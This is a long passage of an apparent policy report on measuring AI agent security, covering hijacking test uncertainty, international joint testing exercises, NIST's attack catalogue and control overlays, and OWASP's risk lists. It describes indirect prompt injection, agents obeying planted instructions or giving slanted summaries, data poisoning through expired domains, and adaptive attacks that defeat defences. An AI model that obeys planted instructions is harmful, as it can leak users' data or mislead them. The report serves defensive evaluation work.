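CAISI published its extensions to AgentDojo in 2025, but its newer test is private. This prevents developers from training on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it or repeating the measurement, so companies have to take the score on trust. Sharing the private material among a few laboratories would help, provided they could show that they get the same results from it.

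Fixed benchmarks still have a limited use because they are inexpensive and anyone can repeat them. A model that fails against last year's public attacks is clearly not ready to read email from strangers, and a developer can rerun a benchmark after each update to check that old weaknesses have not returned. But a good score shows only that the model resists those attacks. A purchasing rule that accepted it as proof of security would reward developers for preparing for the test.

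Written guidance has so far mainly covered fixed tests. In July 2026 the international network of government AI testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), issued a good-practice document that excludes red-teaming and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other texts, for problems specific to testing agents. AI 800-2 was then still a draft and dealt mainly with capabilities. In March, NIST had listed guidelines on agent security as upcoming. Rules for adaptive tests would have to specify how much the attacker knows, how long the search may run and how many tries count, because a laboratory can change the success rate substantially by varying any one of these.

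## The National Physical Laboratory and comparable AI tests

A laboratory that repeats another's hijacking test needs a way to tell whether the two results agree. Physical laboratories have had procedures for this for more than a century. National metrology institutes such as NPL maintain these procedures and keep their countries' most accurate measurement references. NPL has more than 1,400 staff. About 4,500 businesses use it each year, according to Science in Parliament's *PSC Meeting Report 20 May 2025* (2025), and its calibrations reach another 74,000 organisations through accredited laboratories.

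Four ideas from this work could apply to AI security: defining the quantity before measuring it, tracing the result to a reference, stating its uncertainty, and comparing results between laboratories.

### Deciding what to measure

Metrologists call the quantity they intend to measure the *measurand*. "The length of this steel bar" is an incomplete definition of a measurand because it leaves out the temperature, and a one-metre steel bar grows by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre for each degree it warms. Two laboratories could measure the bar correctly at different temperatures and get different lengths, so engineers specify its length at 20°C.

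An agent's attack success rate needs a much fuller definition than the length of a bar. A full definition would name the model's version and settings, the agent's tools and any filters around it, the tasks, what the attacker knows, how long the attacker may search for a working attack, how many tries each task gets, and what counts as success. A one-degree change in temperature alters the bar's length by about 0.001%, whereas the attack success rate CAISI measured rose from 11% to 81% after more work on the attack.

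Tests also define success differently. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report on a joint test of agents by government institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted an agent as failing if it obeyed a planted instruction or refused the user's harmless task. An agent that refuses everything would fail every task in that exercise but have a perfect attack success rate of 0% in CAISI's tests. Both definitions are reasonable, but the resulting figures aren't directly comparable.

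NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) similarly advises evaluators of language models to define what they are measuring before they start, list what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately. The network also warns that automated scoring draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. Hijacking tests are open to this problem because a program can readily check whether an agent sent a file to a stranger, but not whether a planted sentence made the agent give the user a slanted summary.

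### Tracing a result to a reference

A chain of comparisons links a factory's scales to the definition of the kilogram. Each comparison adds uncertainty, which the laboratory has to include in the final result. According to NPL's *The Future of Metrology*, all seven base units of the international system have been defined by constants of nature since a revision in 2018, so the chain for mass no longer ends at a single piece of metal.

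Tests of how easily an agent can be hijacked have no constant of nature to calibrate against. The nearest substitute would be a reference system, similar to the samples of known composition that chemists use to check their equipment. Several laboratories would choose one model with published weights, freeze its files and settings, and agree on its attack success rate under a set procedure. A new laboratory would run the same procedure on that model before testing anything else. If the agreed rate was 40% and the new laboratory got 25%, it would have to find the fault before anyone relied on its other results.

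This would not work with a commercial service, because the company can change the model behind it without telling anyone. A result for such a service needs a version and a date, and may not hold after the next update. The reference model would also become outdated, because once every competent laboratory could hijack it 99% of the time, it could no longer be used to identify which laboratories were good at attacking.

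Much of NPL's work on AI uses "traceability" in a different sense. NPL describes tools for tracing measurement information through AI systems, which involves the origin and quality of data and the uncertainty of the output. Such tools might help a hospital decide how far to trust a program that reads scans, but they would not show how well the program withstands an attack.

### Stating the uncertainty

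Metrologists consider a result incomplete without a stated uncertainty. They list the sources of error they know of, estimate a standard uncertainty for each, and combine these estimates. If the sources are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared standard uncertainties. Laboratories usually double this figure to get the *expanded uncertainty*. The range from the result minus the expanded uncertainty to the result plus the expanded uncertainty should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

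The uncertainty published with AI results often covers only the choice of tasks, the subject of much of NIST's statistical guidance. For a hijacking test, it should also cover the randomness of the model's answers, luck in the search for attacks, scoring mistakes, and any settings that the definition left open. If the choice of tasks contributes a standard uncertainty of 2 points and luck in the search contributes 3, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of 4 + 9, or 3.6 points. Doubling this gives an expanded uncertainty of 7.2 points. A laboratory that considered only the tasks would have reported 4. Estimating the contribution from luck requires repeating the whole search several times, which is expensive, and this is probably why it is so often left out.

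### Comparing two laboratories

Two laboratories test the same agent and report attack success rates of 12% and 18%, each with an expanded uncertainty of 4 points. To decide whether the results *x*₁ and *x*₂ agree, metrologists divide the difference by the combined expanded uncertainty:

*E* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

The difference is 6 points, and the square root of 16 + 16 is 5.66, so *E* is about 1.06. By the usual rule, results agree if *E* is at most 1. These results disagree, so the laboratories need to examine their methods.

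The comparison fails even though the two ranges, 8% to 16% and 14% to 22%, overlap. For both ranges to contain the true value, one laboratory's result would have to be too low and the other's too high, which is less likely than a similar error in just one of them. Still, 1.06 is a narrow failure. Even laboratories that did everything properly would exceed 1 in about one comparison in twenty, so it is sensible to look for a cause and perhaps repeat the test, without assuming incompetence.

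Whether the results agree depends heavily on the stated uncertainties. If both laboratories had included chance variation in the attack search and reported uncertainties of 7.2 points each, *E* would be 6/10.2, or 0.59, and the results would agree. The gap might be due only to chance variation that neither laboratory had counted. But a laboratory can agree with almost any other by claiming a large enough uncertainty, so other experts need to review the claim. For example, if both laboratories used the same tasks, the choice of tasks cannot explain any of the gap, and including it in the uncertainty would hide a real disagreement.

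### When governments ran the same tests

Government institutes have tried comparisons of this kind. They set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and it took its present name, abbreviated NAAIMES, in December 2025. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

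For the network's pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with published weights. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on two public benchmarks:

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, % correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
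| Reading comprehension, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first results were more than 6 points apart. After exchanging code and reading the transcripts together, the institutes traced the differences to the limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software extracted the final answer, neither of which reflects the model's mathematical ability.

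The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic ones. The ± figures are about the size of the standard errors that the usual formula gives for these benchmarks. Doubling them produces an *E* of about 9.4 for the British and American reading scores, which is a very large disagreement by metrological standards. The stated uncertainties must therefore have left out the largest source of variation, the prompt. Put another way, the two institutes measured different quantities, the model's performance with simple instructions and its performance with refined ones.

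NAAIMES now advises evaluators always to score answers the same way, but to choose whether to use the same prompts based on the purpose of the test. A test of what a model can do may need a different prompt for each model. Evaluators face the same choice when they test agents for hijacking. They can use identical attacks on every agent, which makes the procedure uniform, or the best attack found for each agent, which comes closer to measuring the danger.

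#### The joint test of agents

The network's third exercise, apparently its latest, tested AI agents. The network published the first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), and the report by Seah and colleagues followed in 2026. The report does not list the US as a participant, although one of the benchmarks ran on CAISI's software.

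Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two unnamed models, a large one with private weights and a smaller one with published weights. Some of the tasks were hijacking tasks from AgentDojo and a similar suite, InjecAgent. Staff at the institutes then judged the agents' actions, and two other language models judged them separately.

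The large model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the small one 23%. These averages combine hijacking tasks, openly malicious requests and harmless jobs that an agent could handle carelessly. France's institute found such an overall rate "extremely difficult to interpret". On the hijacking tasks in Hindi, for example, the large model passed 61% and the small one 11%.

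Agents passed some tests for reasons that had little to do with security. Sometimes they copied a planted instruction as ordinary text without treating it as an order, which led Seah and colleagues to call for more realistic attacks. Agents also resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, because they also failed to use their tools more often, and it expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence, which evaluators may mistake for protection if they don't also measure competence.

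The judges were another source of error. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, usually because the judge was too lenient. Adding more tasks would not remove this bias. A laboratory that relied on either judge could not justify claiming an uncertainty of 4 points unless it had compared the judge's verdicts with human ones and corrected for the difference.

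The UK led the other part, which tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. They started from common settings and then varied them.

In this exercise, removing one of the agent's tools, rewording its prompt or doubling the amount of text it could process had no significant effect on success, although UK AISI recalled learning from earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact". Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other, though the detailed results and the key findings disagree about which. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. With the standard prompt, the two models solved about 68% and 57% of the tasks in one benchmark, but only 11% and 8% in the other.

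Faults in the test environment also caused failures. In one exercise, the instructions were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another, neither agent could download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both failed all ten attempts. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. A broken tool makes an agent look less capable in these exercises, but it could make an agent look more secure in a hijacking test, because an attack that depends on sending an email will fail if the email tool doesn't work.

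The exercise does not show whether two institutes would get the same hijacking rate for the same agent, because Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks for everyone, and the results of the hacking tests compare models and settings rather than institutes. The 2024 pilot was closer to what metrologists mean by a comparison, but it involved no attacks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced further guidance after the network met in Seoul in July 2026, with particular attention to what agents can do.

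### The objection that security is not like length

A sceptic could reply that better procedures will not make security a physical quantity. An object's weight doesn't change when it is measured on a better balance, but an attacker can read the test report and try something else. A result of "12%, plus or minus 4 points" may therefore describe the test accurately and still, like CAISI's 11%, greatly underestimate the danger.

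In slides on NPL's work, Bhandari (2024) left open the question of how traceability, uncertainty and calibration could inform standards and policy for AI. NPL argues for metrics and methods that are traceable, scientifically proven and, "ideally, internationally agreed". Such methods do not require a natural unit of security, so the sceptic is attacking a stronger claim than metrologists have mostly made.

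Comparable AI tests have a good precedent in the hardness testing of metals. In a common version of the Rockwell test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a set force for a set time, and the depth of the dent determines the hardness number. A different cone or force would give a different number, and no law of nature makes one choice correct. Laboratories can still compare results because they follow an agreed procedure and check their machines on reference blocks. An attack success rate could work the same way, with a fixed search program in place of the cone and a frozen model in place of the block.

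The analogy holds for comparing two agents, or two laboratories, on the same day. It doesn't hold for predictions, because attackers can improve while the diamond used to test steel stays the same. Duncan, in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, goes too far for security when he presents metrology as the approach needed to validate AI systems, "ensuring they perform as intended". A measurement can show that an agent fails, but a pass applies only to the attacker used in the procedure, so a certificate ought to describe that attacker and be dated.

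### The Centre for AI Measurement

The UK government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL, on 29 January 2026. The contract with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and is worth £10.5 million before VAT, or about £2.6 million a year. DSIT awarded it without competition because it saw no reasonable alternative for technical reasons, according to its contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The Centre is part of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* puts at £11 million, so the Centre must account for most of the fund.

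The contract gives NPL four duties:

- set up a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of tools for testing AI;
- carry out research on good practice, evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems;
- help companies develop and check products for AI assurance, meaning the work of producing evidence that a system is fit for use;
- share knowledge with the assurance industry, measurement researchers and international partners.

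The published targets are not demanding. NPL must produce at least three research outputs a year, and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total.

None of the four duties mentions security, although NPL's announcement refers to "secure, transparent and trustworthy" AI and its chief executive, Peter Thompson, listed national security among the benefits. Security tests would fit easily under the research duty, but these documents allocate none of the budget to them.

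The Centre is also only in the first year of a four-year contract, and its visible output so far is mostly consultation and organisation, which is about what one would expect at this stage. In September 2026 NPL was still asking outsiders which testing problems it should tackle first. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) describes its call for evidence on methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure, open until 9 October. NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November. The programme, published in *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, included two short talks on measurement protocols and a panel on measurement science, but no session devoted to security. The speakers included a deputy director of UK AISI and the co-founder of Advai, a company that tests AI for resistance to attack. NPL had also published *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke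 and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a scientific meeting on AI metrics, but that meeting took place in October 2025, before the contract began.

NPL could probably contribute most by doing the duller work nobody else has taken on: choosing a reference model, listing the uncertainties in hijacking tests, and organising a round in which UK AISI, CAISI and a few companies all test the same frozen agent. Hiring people to attack models would add little, because UK AISI already has people who are good at it.

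NPL's earlier work on AI includes a Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence. A life cycle follows a system through stages such as design, testing, use and retirement, so developers can collect evidence at each stage. This suits security well because an agent that was safe in testing may become dangerous when somebody connects it to a mailbox.

NPL also runs the AI Standards Hub with the Alan Turing Institute and BSI, the UK's national standards body. The Hub catalogues AI standards, trains people to use them and encourages more people to help write them, but it does not adopt standards itself. Its summit in Glasgow in March 2026 was about how standards, measurement and assurance fit together. The Hub is a natural way for NPL's laboratory work to reach the committees that write documentary standards. A committee that wants to require resistance to prompt injection needs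 a reliable test to cite, and NPL does not appear to have published one yet.

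## NIST's catalogue of attacks and its security controls for AI

Without an agreed test for AI security, standards writers can still name the attacks and tell organisations which defences to put in place. NIST catalogues the attacks in NIST AI 100-2 and is turning the defences into security controls for AI. The catalogue's latest final edition is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), whose authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and UK AISI. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on the way models learn from data. The catalogue excludes ordinary break-ins to the computers that run a model, although these can do just as much harm.

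### How the catalogue sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which classifies things or forecasts outcomes, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They then sort each attack by the stage at which it happens (training or use), the attacker's goal, the access it requires and what the attacker knows. There are four goals:

- *Availability*: the attacker stops other people from using the system, for example with a planted instruction that sends a chatbot into a long, pointless task.
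- *Integrity*: the attacker makes the system produce a result of the attacker's choosing. Researchers have printed spectacle frames that make a face recognition system take the wearer for somebody else.
- *Privacy*: the attacker learns something secret, such as training data, a model's parameters or a user's files.
- *Misuse*: the attacker gets round the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its output. This goal applies only to generative AI.

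An attacker's access can mean control over the training data, the model itself, or the documents and web pages the model reads, or only the ability to send it queries. Attackers of predictive AI may also control the software's source code or the labels on training examples. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by their knowledge, adding a "gray-box" category between the white-box and black-box extremes. A gray-box attacker might know a model's design but not its parameters.

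Under this scheme, an email containing instructions for an agent to forward its user's inbox is a privacy attack on a generative system in use. The attacker needs control over something the model reads, but no access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and list it as NISTAML.015. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user.

For a defender, access is probably the most useful of these categories because it shows where a defence could work. Guarding the training data or tightening logins would not protect against the email. The goals separate attacks less clearly. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy because attackers can use it for all three. Other documents can use the numbers to refer to exactly the same attack, although NIST has flagged an error on the first page of the index that Vassilev and colleagues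 published.

### The listed defences and their limits

Vassilev and colleagues list defences for each class of attack and are frank about how far they go. The main ones are:

| Attack | Defences | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Training on attack examples, randomised smoothing, formal verification | Lower accuracy, higher costs, and verification that doesn't scale to large models |
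| Data poisoning | Removing suspicious examples, training methods that tolerate some bad data, checking downloaded data | Stealthy examples escape removal, especially in very large collections |
| Backdoors | Reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the trained model, retraining it | Mostly designed for image classifiers and triggers that stay the same |
| Direct prompt injection | Safety training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring users, limiting queries | Models remain highly vulnerable, and attackers can fool the filters too |
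| Indirect prompt injection | Training models to trust some sources more than others, detectors, marking or removing untrusted instructions | No full protection against all known techniques |

Some defences, such as checking downloads, work against only one route of attack. Publishers of training data often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the material itself. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put poisoned material there. If the publisher also supplies a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, the person downloading it can detect the change. But the hash will still match if the attacker poisoned the file before the publisher computed the hash.

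Randomised smoothing is one of the few defences with a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the model classify each copy, and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins clearly enough, no small change to the original picture can alter the result. With noise of standard deviation σ and a share *p* of copies giving the winning answer, the guarantee covers changes up to a size of

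*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, then *r* is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

This is a small amount. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a change of 0.64 spread evenly over them would alter each by about 0.0017, less than half a step on an ordinary screen's 256-level brightness scale. The guarantee would hold against noise too faint to see, but not against the black and white stickers that researchers have put on road signs to fool a classifier. In practice the defender also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, which makes the guaranteed size slightly smaller.

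Most of the other defences have no guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues contrast them with modern cryptography, where mathematicians can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. AI developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. Some of the mathematical results are discouraging. One implies that if a model has any chance of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Such a prompt may be very hard to find, but a developer can't expect to train the problem away completely.

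Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how an organisation should decide what to do about these attacks. They give the security of agents only two paragraphs and describe research on it as early. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). According to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and the matching defences, and has a separate index for them. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

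### From attacks to controls

NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a defence written as a checkable requirement. The catalogue groups controls by subject and gives each a code. For example, AC-06, on least privilege, is the sixth control in the access control family. Many controls contain blanks, called parameters, for the organisation to fill in. Each has a "discussion", which explains the control but adds no requirements. US federal agencies have to use SP 800-53 for most of their systems, and many companies use it by choice.

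No organisation needs every control, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting selections for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a baseline to one technology, industry or kind of system. Pillitteri and Vassilev explained in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (2025) that anyone may write an overlay, and that the writer can add, change or remove controls and fill in their blanks. A hospital association could write one for scanners, for example.

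NIST's overlays for AI will cover five situations, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes:

- an organisation uses generative AI, such as an assistant that summarises its documents;
- it uses predictive AI, perhaps to screen job applications or assess borrowers;
- it uses a single AI agent;
- it uses several agents that work together;
- a developer builds AI models and has to protect them.

The first four use cases are for organisations that use AI. NIST plans to publish the overlays in four volumes, with both agent cases in one, and does not require anyone to adopt them.

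The project's premise is that AI systems are software running on ordinary computers, so most of the controls they need already exist. Pillitteri and Vassilev said the controls would "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Organisations that use SP 800-53 also already have staff who know it and procedures for checking compliance. The argument is strong for threats such as an employee tampering with training data or a thief copying a model's files. It is weaker for prompt injection, because programmers can't send commands and data to a language model separately, as they can with a database.

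To write an overlay, NIST takes a use case, looks up the relevant attacks in AI 100-2 and finds controls in SP 800-53 that would make each attack harder or less damaging. It then checks which controls an organisation is likely to have already and adapts the controls to the use case. In their example for model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model itself, Pillitteri and Vassilev listed eleven controls, including limiting who may change the model, recording every change, checking that files are intact and vetting suppliers.

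### One control, before and after

The first overlay will cover predictive AI. In January 2026, NIST published an annotated outline with two example uses (NIST, 2026). In one, a company uses sensor readings to predict when its machines will fail. In the other, it scans applicants' CVs, predicts which candidates will do well and updates the model after interviews and hires. NIST assumes in both examples that the company already meets the baseline for moderate impact.

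RA-05, on monitoring and scanning for vulnerabilities, shows what an overlay changes:

| | General control | Outline for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Scan systems for vulnerabilities and deal with the ones that matter | No change |
| How often | A blank for the organisation to fill in | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses after a risk assessment |
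| Discussion | Explains scanning for any information system | Adds machine learning frameworks, fast-changing libraries, computing resources and model files |
| Attacks from AI 100-2 | None | Targeted poisoning and model poisoning |

Suppose the company with the CV model scans its servers on the first of each month and retrains the model on the latest hires on the tenth. The general control would let it wait three weeks for the next scan, but the AI version calls for a new scan after a significant retraining. The company would also have to consider the libraries it used for the retraining, which the regular scan may have ignored. The new scan should find any known flaws in them.

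The scan would probably not find the two attacks that the outline links to the control. In a targeted poisoning attack, an attacker might add a few falsified records to the training data so that the model favours a particular applicant. The flaw would be in what the model has learned, not in an outdated library or an obviously malicious file. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and say that developers need new methods, beyond ordinary scanning, to detect a poisoned model. An auditor could therefore mark RA-05 as met for a company whose model is compromised.

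NIST worked out eleven controls in the outline. It changed only the discussion for ten of them and also filled in a parameter for RA-05, but it left every requirement unchanged. For least privilege, the new discussion advises giving each training pipeline and each monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to the data it needs. The advice is sensible, but a company could meet the requirement without following it. Five of the eleven controls are already in the moderate baseline, so for those the overlay mostly adds explanation.

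NIST described its outline of the overlay as incomplete, so judging the overlay by it would be unfair. NIST listed 48 more controls for possible inclusion and asked whether AI needs new ones that SP 800-53 lacks. Some of the outline's links between controls and attacks also look provisional. For instance, it links a control on denial of service to model extraction, the theft of a model through queries. The catalogue's energy-latency attacks, which overload a system with inputs that take a lot of computation to process, seem a better match.

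### Drafts that have not appeared

NIST released a concept paper for the overlays on 14 August 2025. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* invited readers to help develop them. NIST first hoped to publish a draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Instead, it published the outline on 8 January 2026 and set a new target of the end of June 2026 for the predictive AI draft.

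The date changed again in May, when Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the predictive AI draft in the summer and the one on agents between late summer and early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. The outline had put agents last in the series, so NIST seems to have moved that draft up. Pillitteri said that speed was the administration's priority and that publishing the drafts one at a time would let NIST learn from each.

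Neither draft was on the project's page when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The only news there was the project's new name, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which followed the September order on terminology. The page still listed no draft overlay on 2 December, and neither draft seems to have been published elsewhere. In January, NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027, if it had the resources.

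Part of the delay may be because an overlay on agents needs a catalogue of attacks on agents, and NIST released its draft of one only in November. This can't explain the delay to the predictive AI overlay, since the attacks it draws on have been in the catalogue since March 2025.

### Comment by Slack

NIST normally publishes a complete draft, waits several weeks for written comments and then revises. To gather comments on the overlays faster, it also opened a Slack channel where anyone can talk to the NIST staff in charge and react to ideas before a draft exists. It discussed the outline at a workshop on 14 January 2026, six days after publishing it, and took first comments by email until 13 February.

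The channel clearly helps small companies and individual engineers, who can correct a mistake in a few lines without writing a formal submission. It probably also improves the drafts, because people who run AI systems can say early that a control is unworkable. But NIST's rules for the channel forbid sharing proprietary or other sensitive information, so a company that has suffered an attack can describe it there only in general terms, without the details that the people drafting controls would most like to know.

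Slack is also a poor place to settle disagreements. Someone who objects to a control there may get an answer within the hour or no answer at all. NIST archives the messages, but says that opinions in the channel are not official records. ISO/IEC committees, by contrast, must answer every comment on a draft, which is slow but leaves a record of what they rejected and why.

The overlays have been slow so far, even with the Slack channel, and a lack of comments doesn't seem to be the cause. CAISI received more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security. The request is part of its wider AI Agent Standards Initiative and will inform the agent overlay. The agency still has to read and reconcile the responses, turn them into controls and approve the drafts, and Slack does little to shorten that work.

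### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is writing a second document for readers who need to set priorities before they choose controls. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework is a widely used list of results that a security programme should achieve. The profile follows the structure of the Framework's second version, so an organisation can add AI to its existing plan. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, after a year in which more than 6,500 people joined the group advising on it.

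The Profile is broader than the overlays, covering how to secure AI systems, use AI for defence and resist attacks that criminals carry out with AI. For example, one outcome in the Framework is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. The draft Profile recommends giving each AI system a unique identity so that staff can trace what it did. An overlay would go further and name the controls that an assessor should check.

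Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026. Many commenters asked for more on agents, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) set out three ways to add it: a separate section, additions throughout, or additions only where agents matter most. Sample text for the second option advises keeping an agent's passwords in a secure store and out of its prompts, where an attacker might get the agent to reveal them. It also refers readers to OWASP's guidance. In May 2026 NIST was still revising the Profile, and Pillitteri expected the first full public draft that summer if the agency approved it. A final version was to follow another workshop and possibly a second draft.

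### Do the defences work?

Defences against adversarial inputs have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe how the security researchers Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences. Tramèr's team studied each defence and designed an attack for it, whereas the original tests had often used known attacks that took no account of the defence.

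Prompt injection studies from 2025 and 2026 also found that attacks adapted to a defence or model succeeded far more often than older attacks. This held in both CAISI's hijacking tests and the research that Dziemian and colleagues cite. Attack success rates vary widely between models, so training does help, but none of these results supports treating any listed defence as sufficient.

Published results overstate how well defences work because the people who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and a rigorous test requires them to spend weeks trying to break their own work. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this kind of testing but acknowledge that it is difficult and slow. A standards committee that picked the defence with the lowest reported attack success rate might be picking the one with the weakest test.

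A defence that fails against experts may still be worth having, because many real attackers are not experts. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without the mathematical methods common in the academic literature. Even a modest defence would make such attacks harder. But this argument weakens as attacks become easier to automate. CAISI already uses automated red-teaming to search for new injections with little human effort, and criminals could build something similar.

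### Limiting the damage

Many security engineers would reply that a defence needn't stop every attack. They prefer several layers, so that an attack that gets past one still has to get past the others. Vassilev and colleagues go further and suggest that designers assume a model exposed to malicious text will sometimes follow the instructions in it.

Adding more filters is the less convincing of two ways to layer defenses. If a filter and a model each stop 90% of planted instructions and fail independently, only 1% of attacks succeed. But the filter is often a language model too, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect. In the worst case, every instruction that gets past the filter also works on the model, and 10% of attacks succeed. An attacker with 25 independent tries would then have a 93% chance of succeeding at least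 once, and would have a 22% chance even at the 1% rate.

Restricting what the model can do is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. An assistant that can read email but not send it cannot forward the inbox to a stranger, even if an attacker manipulates it. This is the principle of least privilege. SP 800-53 has long contained controls of this kind, which is a point in favour of the overlays.

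Vassilev and colleagues mention two ways to apply the idea to agents: using several models with different permissions, and letting models reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. A designer might combine them to handle meeting requests. One model reads a stranger's email but has no tools, and can return only a date and a time in a fixed format. A second model can change the calendar but never sees the email. An instruction planted in the email could still produce the wrong date, but it couldn't pass the second model a command to send out files.

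Such limits make the assistant less useful. Not every email can be reduced to a date and a time, and people buy agents to read free text and act on it. Asking the user to approve each risky action is a compromise, though a user who sees fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

Permissions also can't prevent harm that an agent can do with the access its job requires. An agent that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, so least privilege would not stop the attack in Gray Swan's competition that hid an urgent message that way. It also would not stop an agent from giving its user a slanted summary. Layered controls therefore work well against large-scale theft and sabotage, but much less well against small acts of deception, which are also harder to notice.

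No one yet knows how much protection the overlays would give in practice. The January outline gives no test results for its controls, and NIST has not published a comparison of AI systems with and without those controls. CAISI could use its existing tests to make one for agents. It could run the same attacks on an agent with full access to a mailbox and on one that needs approval before it sends anything, then count the harmful actions and completed tasks for each.

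## OWASP's top ten lists of AI security risks

NIST starts from a catalogue of attacks and works towards controls, while OWASP's volunteers rank the ten risks they think a developer should deal with first. They have published three such lists for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and one for AI agents. The lists are free and short enough to read in an afternoon, and security companies use them widely. How much to trust the ranking depends on how the volunteers decide it.

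### From a weekend's draft to ten entries

ChatGPT wrote most of the first draft of OWASP's top ten list for LLM applications. In the spring of 2023 Steve Wilson, then chief product officer of the software company Contrast Security, was collecting research on LLM security and summarising it with ChatGPT. In the O'Reilly book chapter *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls showing ChatGPT some entries from OWASP's list for web applications and asking for a similar list for LLMs. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who wrote the first web list in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue.

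Wilson wrote version 0.1 in one weekend, and the OWASP Foundation approved the project in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. OWASP counted over 370 volunteers at version 0.5 (OWASP, 2023) and over 440 at version 0.9. Nearly 500 had joined by version 1.0, released by early August, but only about a quarter of them contributed actively.

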